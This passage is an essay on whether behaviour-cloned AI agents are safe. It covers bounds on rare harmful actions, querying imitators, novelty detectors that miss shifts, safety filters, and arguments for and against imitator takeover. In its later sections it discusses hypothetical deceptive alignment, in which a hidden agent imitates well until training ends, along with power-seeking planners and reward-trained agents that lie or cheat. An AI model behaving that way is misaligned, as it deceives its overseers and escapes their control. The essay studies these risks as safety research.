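| Expected events with people | Limit for the policy if D² = 0.01 | Limit for the policy if D² = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 102 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 121 | 4 |
| 100 | 400 | 121 |

With D² = 0.01, an event that never happens in human sessions may still happen in up to 1% of the policy's sessions. This limit can't be made much lower, because a policy that copies clerks perfectly in 99% of sessions and merges unrelated suppliers in the rest has a D² of just over 0.01.

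A stronger guarantee would be that the policy does each thing at most, say, twice as often as people do. The policy could then never cause an event that people never cause. Training with log loss does not guarantee this, because it penalizes a policy only for assigning too little probability to what people did. Moving 1% of the probability to unrelated merges adds −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, to the loss for each demonstration, no matter how much those merges cost the firm.

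More data lowers the limit, but slowly. Under the bound that Foster and colleagues proved, a class of a million policies needs about 3,400 demonstrations to bring D² down to 0.01 with 95% probability. The same class would need about 34 million to keep the rate of every event that people never cause below one in a million sessions. The recordings also can't prove that people never do something. If none of 10,000 recorded sessions contains an unrelated merge, the true human rate could still plausibly be 3 in 10,000.

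Like the bound on extra cost, these limits hold only for the environment and starting conditions of the recordings.

### What training leaves open

Even in the original environment, D² limits only how often the policy does something people never do, not what happens afterward. A trajectory that people never produce has P(τ) = 0 and adds exactly Q(τ) to D². If nobody ever opens the merge dialog and the policy opens it in 1% of sessions, those sessions add 0.01 to D², whether the policy closes the dialog at once or merges suppliers for the rest of the day.

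The training loss has the same gap because it covers only recorded screens. Training affects what the policy does in the merge dialog only through how the network generalizes from those screens.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that an idealized learner has a similar problem. The learner considers every computer program that might describe the demonstrator. It initially gives shorter programs more weight, then adjusts the weights by how well each program predicts the recordings. For any program that describes a clerk, there is another that behaves identically until the merge dialog first opens and then merges everything. If the dialog never opens in the recordings, both programs fit them equally well, and adding more such recordings never changes their relative weight. If the altered program is 20 bits longer, it keeps about a millionth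 of the original's weight.

A one-in-a-million chance may not matter by itself, but it matters more if developers then train the imitator with rewards and penalize departures from its original behavior, as they do with language models. If merging everything earns a high reward, switching to it after the dialog opens incurs a total penalty of only about 20 bits, however long the merging continues. An experiment with a language model gave some support for this argument. The researchers describe the resulting behavior as bad but not catastrophic.

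### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that asks for help when plausible descriptions of the demonstrator disagree. At each step, it does the following:

1. Weight each hypothesis about the demonstrator by its initial plausibility and by how well it has predicted the demonstrator's actions so far.
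2. Rank the hypotheses by weight. Keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it.
3. For each action, find the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses assigns to it.
4. Take each action with that lowest probability. With the probability left over, ask the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose the merge dialog opens and two hypotheses remain. One predicts a 95% chance that a clerk would close the dialog and a 5% chance that the clerk would merge the suppliers. The other predicts 30% and 70%. The agent uses the lower probability for each action, so it closes the dialog with probability 30%, merges the suppliers with probability 5%, and asks a clerk with the remaining 65%. The clerk's answer helps show which hypothesis is right.

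If the true description of the clerk is among the kept hypotheses, the probability that the agent chooses an action by itself is never higher than the probability that the clerk would choose it. The clerk's own answers can add to this probability. In the example, if clerks really merge 5% of the time, the overall probability of a merge is 5% + 65% × 5%, or about 8%. The total at any step is still at most twice the clerk's probability, and an action that the clerk would never take remains impossible, neither of which the Hellinger bound guarantees.

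The paper's main theorem extends the idea to whole runs. Let p be the probability that some event happens within t steps if the demonstrator acts throughout. With the imitator in charge, the probability that it happens while the true hypothesis stays among those kept is at most

t²s / [ln(t²s/(27p)) − 3·ln ln(1 + (t²s/(27p))^(1/3))]³

Here s = A·α⁻³·(24/w + 12), where A is the number of possible actions and w is the initial weight of the true hypothesis.

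The bound approaches zero as p does, but extremely slowly. With A = 10, t = 100, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, it falls below 1 only if p is less than about 10^(−2,700,000). For a run this short, allowing at most a factor of two per step gives a much tighter bound of 2¹⁰⁰·p, or about 10³⁰·p. The theorem's bound does not double with every step, so it is the better one for very long runs. The theorem also covers an agent that learns as it acts and can never start again.

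The assumptions are demanding. The demonstrator's policy must be among the hypotheses, which the paper describes as infeasible in many settings. A demonstrator must be available to answer the agent's requests for as long as the agent runs. The environment must respond to an action in the same way regardless of who chose it. α must also be well below w, and the paper gives no general method for estimating w. The theorem does not cover runs in which the true hypothesis drops out at any point, which happens with probability at most α/w, or 1% in the example above.

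The guarantee also depends on the agent asking questions, though it asks less and less often. Over its lifetime, the expected sum of the cubes of its asking probabilities is at most s. Because s contains α⁻³, reducing the 1% chance of failure to 0.1% raises this limit a thousandfold. The number of questions can be far lower. In a toy example, the agent learned to request restaurants for a travel agency's three clients, starting from about half a million hypotheses. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked an average of 487 times, on roughly 4% of the recommendations it had to make, and no client left. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 paper that the method is intractable with a realistic range of hypotheses and needs approximation.

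Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, instead assume that a mentor's action in one situation is almost as good in a similar one. Even under this assumption, in the worst case an agent must keep asking the mentor for help at a steady rate or almost certainly cause irreparable harm. If the mentor's policy also belongs to a class simple enough to learn, the agent's extra risk and its rate of asking both approach zero.

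*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to agents that must also do the task well. Its bound on the total shortfall grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, the bound averages about 0.03 per step for one dimension and 0.53 for ten. A computer screen probably needs far more than ten. Similarity is also hard to define for software, where the merge dialog may look almost the same as a harmless one.

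### Novelty detectors and their blind spots

Many practical systems use a novelty detector, which estimates whether a situation is unlike the training data. In a common method called ensemble disagreement, developers train several networks from different random starting points and have the agent stop or ask for help when their outputs diverge. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda cite an experiment in which asking an expert in such cases, along with other safeguards, made an imitator more robust.

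The querying imitator's hypotheses include ones that fit the recordings but behave differently in the merge dialog, while an ensemble might not include any. Five networks trained on the same recordings may all have learned to press the highlighted button. They would then agree in the merge dialog, and the agent would merge the suppliers without asking.

*Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) reports that, for one type of learner, an ensemble's disagreement often stayed below the alarm threshold, so the learner received approval almost everywhere. The learner may have stayed in familiar situations, or the ensemble's members may have agreed in unfamiliar ones, and the disagreement score alone cannot distinguish the two.

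Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested ensemble disagreement on a world model, not a policy. Three networks predicted how a simulated block would move when pushed, and the researchers changed the conditions partway through. When the floor became slippery, errors in the block's predicted position rose to 2.8 times their usual size, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times its usual level. An alarm based on disagreement sounded in 5% of normal runs but only 2% of runs with the slippery floor. A change in lighting, which did not affect the block's motion, raised disagreement more than any physical change did.

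The networks made almost no use of the block's recent motion, which would have shown that the floor was slippery. Khan and Šiljak therefore doubt that a more varied ensemble would help. Comparing each prediction with what happened next did reveal the change, but in invoicing that check would come only after the merge. Under normal conditions, disagreement among the networks was a reasonable guide to which next-step predictions would be wrong. The study covers one task and three lightly trained networks.

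A similar failure is possible in the accounting program. If an update makes the "Save" button also send the payment without changing how the button looks, every network in the ensemble will probably still click it.

*Act, Think or Abstain* (2026) lists several other kinds of detector. One uses a policy's own training loss as a warning sign. FAIL-Detect scores how typical a situation is and needs no examples of failure. SAFE learns to predict failure from a network's internal features, and its predictions carry over to new tasks. Testing a detector on successful runs can show how often it gives false alarms, but not how many failures it will miss. A detector that checks every step and gives a false alarm once in a thousand checks would interrupt the ten-minute invoicing run about 18 times.

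### When a safety filter causes the shift

A safety filter replaces actions that could lead to harm with permitted ones. It can limit harm directly, without relying on the policy to resemble the people it imitates. But *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (Geiger and Straehle, 2022) shows that a filter added only after training can take the policy into situations it never learned to handle.

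In their example, a car follows another at a constant distance. The human driver always keeps that distance. The cloned policy occasionally drifts too close, but it has learned to recover. Developers then add a filter that forbids getting too close. The next time the car starts to drift, the only permitted action is to pull onto the side strip. The policy has never been there and has not learned how to return, so the car stays there for the rest of the trip.

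With the filter, a car that starts to drift with probability 0.0001 at each step spends an average of about 48 out of 1,000 steps on the side strip. Without the filter, it would spend about 0.2 steps away from its normal position, assuming each drift lasts two steps. Geiger and Straehle prove that adding a filter after training can make the gap between the policy's performance and the human's grow with the square of the horizon. If the policy trains with the filter in place and learns to match the human's behavior closely under it, the gap grows only linearly. The gap measures departure from the human's driving rather than danger, so it may be large even when the car is safe on the side strip.

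Training with the filter made little difference in the researchers' experiment with recorded highway traffic. Cars with a filter never crashed or left the road, whether or not they had trained with it, while cars without one did in 11% to 22% of runs. Training with the filter brought the cars' paths at most about 4.5% closer to the human ones, but the experiment compared paths over only four seconds, which leaves little time for errors to compound.

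The filter's guarantee also depended on a known model of how cars move and on limits to what other drivers could do. A filter for an accounting program would need a list of harmful actions. If merging is on that list, the agent can never merge two suppliers, however poorly it copies clerks. But it may keep trying the blocked button and stay in the merge dialog until the session ends. A filter that called a clerk when the agent got stuck could get it back to the invoice, if a clerk was available.

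## The argument that imitation of humans is bounded, premise by premise

Some researchers think that a policy that imitates people would need few such safeguards, because people almost never cause catastrophes. The 2024 post *Behavior Cloning for Alignment & Immortality* makes this argument for policies cloned from first-person video. It proposes that 1,000 volunteers each wear a camera during all their waking hours for five years. At 14 hours a day, they would record about 25.6 million hours, more than twice as much video as Standard Intelligence collected. The post estimates a cost of about $1.4 million for cameras, storage and organization, excluding model training.

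The model would predict one person's next actions from everything their camera had recorded so far. The post's author expects such a clone to have roughly human intelligence, at least at first, and values no worse than those of the person it copies. The clone might still act badly in situations unlike the recordings, but the author considers this risk "not too great". The author argues that first-person video reveals far more about human thought than web text does, so a model that predicts it well would have to work much as a human brain does and would generalize in similar ways.

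Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend a narrower claim, that an advanced imitator of humans will probably not take control of humanity and then let it die out. Nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who had such control would accept human extinction. An imitator that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and an advanced imitator will probably imitate well. Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who expects an advanced imitator to do this needs to argue for it very carefully.

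Both cases rest on something like these premises:

1. People do not do the feared thing.
2. The clone matches people in the situations that the recordings cover.
3. Its rollouts stay near those situations or return to them.
4. Where they do not, the clone generalizes as people would.

The argument can survive some compounding error, provided that the clone still behaves like a person when its errors lead it into unfamiliar situations. If the clone never left familiar situations, it would not need to generalize.

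### What people do not do

The first premise is most secure when the harm is extinction. For smaller harms it is often false, since clerks merge the wrong supplier records, drivers crash, and some employees steal. Gameplay video also contains a lot of shooting and reckless driving, so a policy cloned from it must distinguish a game from a screen that controls real equipment.

Nobody has gained total control over humanity partly because nobody has been able to. An imitator might have opportunities that no person has had, such as running as thousands of copies at once. Cohen and Hutter also say that very few people would accept extinction. This point does not depend on opportunity, and it is surely right about most people. But it is a judgment about how people would use a kind of power that no recording shows anyone holding, so a clone could learn it only by generalizing.

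### Close imitation and rare disasters

Cohen and Hutter's argument is about a "sufficiently advanced" learner, so the failures of existing clones, such as following the wrong cue or learning from mislabeled key presses, do not refute it. For the same reason, the argument offers no assurance about those clones.

A policy that imitates people closely can still cause a rare disaster, as the Hellinger limits showed. If a policy behaved exactly as people do except that one session in a million ended in disaster, a test of 10,000 sessions would have a 99% chance of containing no disasters. Over a million sessions of actual use, the chance of at least one disaster would be 63%.

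But permitting a rare disaster doesn't make one likely. An imitator's rare errors could take countless forms, most of them harmless. Cohen and Hutter can fairly ask why training would produce the one error that leads to a takeover, and much of their paper examines proposed answers.

### Staying near the recordings

Compounding error can carry rollouts far from the data, although the error can stay small when mistakes are recoverable and demonstrations are varied. The first-person proposal has an advantage over published video here, because a camera worn all day records the slips, corrections and dull stretches that people would cut before publishing.

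A policy cloned from a person's life would have a very long horizon. If it took one action a second for 14 hours a day, it would take about 18.4 million a year. If it departed from the person's behavior once per million actions, it would do so about 18 times a year. These departures would do little damage if the clone recovered from each one within minutes. They could matter more if they stayed in its memory, because the clone bases its predictions on the person's whole past, and after a while much of that past would be the result of the clone's own actions.

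The clone would also face unfamiliar situations from its first step, however accurately it copied. The volunteers have bodies, families and jobs, while the clone would be software that someone had started and given a task. *Behavior Cloning for Alignment & Immortality* suggests cloning people who could speed up AI safety research and putting the clones to work on more powerful systems. No volunteer's footage would show how that person behaves after being copied, paused and restarted. For this use, the third premise is false from the start, and the case for safety depends on how the clone generalizes.

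### Behaving like a person in new situations

Policies that fit the same recordings equally well can act differently in the merge dialog. Even the random starting point of training can affect which of these policies a developer gets, as it did with Cowling's robot arm.

The usual reply is that a rule describing people everywhere is probably simpler than one that describes them on recorded screens and describes something else on all other screens, and that training tends to favor simpler rules. This is a good reason to expect some human-like generalization. However, the simplest rule that fits the recordings may be cruder than the human one. For example, "press the highlighted button" is simpler than a clerk's understanding of supplier records and may predict the clerk's actions almost as well.

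*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a fictional dialogue about AI risk, discusses one character's comparison of language models to an alien actress, who could play human roles without being human underneath. The other character finds the comparison unconvincing. An actress has a life and purposes outside her roles, and much of their dispute is about whether training to imitate would give a network anything similar.

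### Why a failing clone is usually incompetent

The best way to defend the claim is to concede that a clone may generalize badly. When a policy goes wrong far from its data, it usually gets stuck, repeats itself or does something pointless. A deliberate catastrophe would take a long series of well-chosen actions, in situations no person has faced, while people tried to prevent it.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who is pessimistic about the safety of future AI, supports this defense in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). Random outputs almost never add up to a skillful plan, so when an AI carries one out, something must explain the skill. Byrnes thinks that when a language model's abilities come mainly from imitation, the explanation is nearly always that people would produce the same output in similar circumstances. If so, a pure imitator has no obvious source of skill for a project that no person could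 carry out. Its errors would also compound during an attempt to take over the world, making it unreliable at that just as it is at invoicing.

Policies don't always lose their skills outside the training data, though. In the tests by Magne and colleagues, combat skills carried over to a new game much better than knowledge of the rules did. A computer-use policy might similarly remain good at operating software even when its actions no longer fit what the software is doing. In the merge dialog, it could fluently search for a supplier, select a record and dismiss a warning, even though none of these steps served the task.

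Accidents also don't require sustained competence. Merging the records of a firm's two largest suppliers takes a few clicks, and so might deleting a backup or opening the wrong valve. The damage depends mainly on what the agent can control and how quickly someone notices. Cohen and Hutter's argument doesn't cover accidents like these, because it concerns an imitator that first makes everyone defenseless and then causes or allows extinction.

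### A planner with aims of its own

*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), a short post by the AI researcher David Krueger, argues that a clone might be competent without being human-like. People plan, so a flexible model trained to copy their decisions should learn something close to the planning process behind them. It probably won't learn that process exactly, and it could end up planning well toward aims that people do not share. Such a planner would probably seek things that help with almost any aim, such as control over resources.

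In Krueger's example, a person plans only a limited distance ahead, and an AI infers a version of the same process without the limit. Suppose a clerk could spend ten minutes getting administrator access that would then save one minute a day. A clerk who considers only today would count a net loss of nine minutes and not get the access. A policy that plans 30 days ahead would count a net gain of 20 minutes, so it gets the access. The two behave identically on ordinary invoices, so recordings of that work are not enough to distinguish them.

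Cohen and Hutter restate the worry in terms of simplicity. "Accomplish this optimally" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish this as a human would", so an imitator might use the simpler idea to predict what people do. The optimal way to accomplish almost anything might include taking over the world to ensure success.

The main answer is that no person has ever behaved optimally in that sense. People sometimes spend hours on the wording of a paper, or years making smaller computer chips, but even this behavior is easy to distinguish from a plan that begins with world domination. The recordings are therefore strong evidence against the dangerous explanation. A developer also couldn't assemble a dataset of optimal actions by accident, because people generally can't recognize which actions are optimal.

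A second answer covers the possibility that people happened to act optimally in a few contexts. The imitator has to explain the whole dataset, and an explanation in which people act like perfect optimizers in a few contexts but like people in the rest would be needlessly complicated. Cohen and Hutter also consider whether a model might settle on the dangerous explanation because it is only a small change away from the right one. They reply that training scores an explanation by its own predictions, so an advanced learner would probably make the small change.

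In the administrator access example, their answer works if the recordings include clerks who had the chance to get access and passed it up. People often pass up chances to gain money, access or influence, so the answer is strong against a planner that seeks power wherever it can. It is weaker against a planner that differs from people only when it gets an opportunity no recorded person had, such as an offer to run on a thousand more computers.

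Krueger has also suggested that a neural network might learn to plan before it learns the human limits on planning, which would create a dangerous period in between. A clone trained only on recordings does not act during training, so that period would matter mainly if developers stopped training too soon. The original post is tentative and allows that mistakes in imitation may be relatively harmless, and that developers could restrict a model to keep it from learning planning-like solutions.

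### Other arguments for a hidden agent

Cohen and Hutter answer five more arguments that an advanced imitator would cause extinction. The most elaborate adapts a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on deceptive alignment. In this scenario, an agent with its own goal forms inside the network. It realizes that training will change it if it predicts people badly, so it imitates them well until training ends and then pursues its goal. Cohen and Hutter note that Hubinger and colleagues give examples only from reinforcement learning and claim only that deception might happen.

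They make two further objections. The first is that the hidden agent would have to believe that it lives in a lasting world, that training may alter it, and that its choices will later affect that world, but its circumstances give it no reason to form these beliefs. To predict people, it only needs to understand a computation that ends when the prediction comes out.

The second objection is that training would gradually remove the hidden agent. During training, the part of the network that models people produces the answers, and the agent only lets them through. Cohen and Hutter remark that a rock could do this as well. The network would predict better if training used the agent's parameters for something else, and the agent could not prevent this by continuing to approve every answer. Cohen and Hutter admit that this objection depends on how the network is built and is not decisive. How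 quickly training would remove a harmless part is also uncertain.

The remaining arguments are shorter:

- Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that good prediction requires decisions about what to think about, and that whatever makes these decisions would want control of the world's resources to predict better. Cohen and Hutter reply that its choices have only ever affected a computation inside the predictor. The simplest account of their consequences therefore ends there, and does not include the outside world.
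- In 2023, Yudkowsky pointed out that a system able to simulate human planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter reply that computing a plan is different from carrying it out. A simulated plan to build computers by email has no effect unless something sends the emails.
- Gwern Branwen's 2022 story has a model come to believe that it is a character in a tale about an AI that takes over the world, and then act accordingly. Cohen and Hutter reply that a human author could describe such a takeover only in outline, because no human knows how to do it, so an imitation of the author would not know either.
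- Paul Christiano suggested in 2016 that a powerful predictor might take seriously the idea that intelligent beings elsewhere are sending it the data, and might later insert harmful "mistakes". Christiano thinks this is possible, not probable. Cohen and Hutter reply that it is simpler to suppose the same data came from the same range of possible worlds without any beings to send it.

These replies are more convincing for a predictor that learns from fixed recordings than for an agent that keeps learning as it acts. The reply about the simplest account of consequences assumes that nothing in training shows the hidden agent's choices affecting the outside world. In DAgger or reinforcement learning, the policy's earlier actions help determine the later training data, so training does provide some evidence of such effects. The reply to Branwen also doesn't rule out smaller harms. An imitator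 playing a villain could not follow a working plan for world domination, but it could delete a firm's files.

### Strange behavior and catastrophic behavior

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, addressed a related argument in a December 2025 talk. The argument is that AI systems built by current methods will have strange, inhuman motives, so a superintelligent one would be disastrous. Carlsmith finds it plausible that such systems will behave strangely on some unfamiliar inputs. For this to lead to catastrophe, a system must also behave strangely on the particular inputs that matter, and its strange behavior must take the form of seizing power.

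Carlsmith compares this with image classifiers. Someone can alter a picture of a gorilla so that a classifier labels it a school bus, a mistake no person would make. The classifier may still do reasonably well on new pictures that nobody has altered to fool it. Similarly, a clone might respond oddly to thousands of unfamiliar dialogs but do lasting harm in only a few.

This is a good reply to anyone who argues straight from imperfect generalization to disaster. It doesn't show that the inputs that matter are safe, and Carlsmith says that question needs detailed study. An audience member added that a system that searches hard for the best option may find the unusual cases where its judgment is worst, and Carlsmith agreed that this is a reason for concern. A clone that considers only as many options as a person would is less exposed to this problem than Krueger's planner.

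Carlsmith also recommends not changing an AI's abilities and its circumstances at the same time. People could get to know an emulated human brain well before giving it an important job, but what they learned would be less useful if they also gave it a mind-altering drug. A fixed clone suits this advice because its developers can test the same network they later deploy.

### Copying how people learn

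People deal with new situations partly by learning. A clerk given a redesigned invoice form is slow on the first day and quick after a month, so a clone that generalized as people do would also have to improve with practice.

In 2025, the researchers Cole Wyeth and Steven Byrnes debated whether imitation can achieve this. Wyeth had proposed a plan for safe AI that relied on systems that imitate people. Byrnes argued that imitation can capture what a person knows at one moment, but not how the person works out new things over weeks and months.

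Byrnes proposed a test involving AlphaZero, a chess program that learns by playing against itself. Developers would train AlphaZero to a rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, and then train a second network to imitate its whole development up to that point. They would then freeze the second network's weights and see whether it could keep improving to 3500, far beyond any human. Byrnes was confident it could not. Wyeth agreed about current methods, but thought a future imitator could do it if it played about as many practice games as AlphaZero would.

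The disagreement matters for safety because developers may add a separate learning method to make up for what imitation lacks. Byrnes pointed out that the result would be only partly an imitator, so an argument about pure imitators would no longer apply to it. A clone of people who played *Pac-Man* and were always kind to the ghosts would be kind to them too, but it would soon stop if it then learned from the score. In response, Wyeth proposed making imitation the only objective and having the system imitate how people learn along with everything else they do. He accepted that current methods do not imitate people faithfully enough for this.

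Byrnes also asked why the plan needed anything more than a million fast copies of one cloned person. Wyeth replied that it might be hard to imitate someone faithfully for 1,000 years, and that it isn't even clear what correct imitation would be, since nobody has lived that long. In such a case, "as people would" has no definite meaning, and no amount of recordings could give it one.

In the comments on his post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), Byrnes imagined a language model trained on text with all linear algebra removed. The model is then given several textbooks on the subject and has to solve problems that go beyond them. Byrnes predicted that it would fail because its weights would never change. It would have to make sense of the books from scratch each time it produced a word, whereas a person would understand the first chapter before starting the fifth.

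One commenter replied that the model could write explanations suited to how it reads and build on those. Byrnes answered that such notes are only more textbook material. Another commenter thought that the limit, if real, comes from the standard design of language models, and that a network with the right kind of lasting internal state might escape it. Byrnes acknowledged that nobody had run the experiment.

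If Byrnes is right, a fixed clone is more bounded in ability than the person it copies and becomes less human-like the longer it runs. That would make a deliberate catastrophe less likely, but the clone would also still be making the same mistake on the redesigned form a month later.

### Video compared with text

First-person video gives better support than text to the premise that people do not do the feared thing. Web text is full of fiction, including stories in which an AI destroys the world, whereas a camera on a volunteer's shirt mostly records ordinary life. Continuous footage also includes recoveries from mistakes, while a finished document rarely shows the typing errors its author corrected. Training on these recoveries makes a rollout more likely to return to familiar situations.

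The comparison is mixed for matching people where data exist. *Behavior Cloning for Alignment & Immortality* points out that text often results from many edits and from thoughts the author never wrote down. It also quotes Yudkowsky's observation that predicting text can be harder than being a person. For example, a model would have to know how an experiment came out to predict the results section of a scientific paper, while the paper's author learned this only by doing the experiment. Training on text therefore pushes a model beyond human ability in some respects. Copying only a volunteer's actions would not do this, but predicting every frame of the video would, because the frames also show the weather and other people's actions.

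The main disadvantage of video is that it doesn't record actions directly. *Foom & Doom 2* explains why this is easy to overlook. A language model that sees the letter "a" in its training text learns to output "a" in the same context, so observation turns directly into behavior. Someone who watches another person move learns to predict sights and sounds, but receives no commands for their own muscles. Screen recordings need an inverse dynamics model to infer the missing actions. Inferring them from body-camera footage would be harder, since much of the wearer's body is out of view, and the first-person proposal doesn't describe this step.

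Video is also probably weaker support than text for the premise about generalization, despite the hopes expressed in the post. People write about situations they have never been in and explain what would be wrong with acting in certain ways. For example, many people have written about why nobody should seize control of a country, but a volunteer is unlikely to be filmed deciding whether to do so. Recorded conversations would include some of this reasoning, and a model could learn from both video and text. A commenter on the post went further and argued that most video carries so little information that a written description could replace it. That is surely too strong for fine physical movements, but it is more plausible for values.

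### Further training by reward

The argument assumes a system trained only to match people, and Cohen and Hutter restrict their conclusion to such systems. They contrast imitators with agents trained by reinforcement learning to plan over the long term, which they regard as a serious danger because such training is meant to make agents as competent as possible. They want regulators to restrict those agents without placing heavy burdens on imitators.

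Developers often train a clone further with rewards, as Baker and colleagues did in Minecraft. Rewarding the invoicing agent for each completed invoice reinforces any behavior that completes invoices, whether or not a clerk would do it. We can then no longer expect the agent to avoid something because nobody in the recordings did it. The defense from incompetence also weakens, because practice can make the agent skilled in situations that people never reached. Developers can penalize departures from the clone's original behavior, but Cohen and colleagues argued in 2024 that a rare and lasting change can still incur only a modest total penalty.

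It is uncertain how much training by reward is too much. *Foom & Doom 2* gives admittedly invented figures for a language model writing a difficult proof. Its chance of success is 1 in 10⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after imitation, 1% after training on human or AI feedback, and 30% after training that rewards correct answers. On these figures, nearly all of the improvement comes from imitation, and Byrnes thinks that is why language models have mostly seemed decent. But rewarding success selects for competence by any means, which Byrnes expects to favor lying and cheating unless developers find a way to prevent it. Some of the cheating in early systems came from faulty training tasks, which developers can fix. As reward accounts for more of a model's ability, the decent behavior of earlier models becomes weaker evidence of how it will behave.
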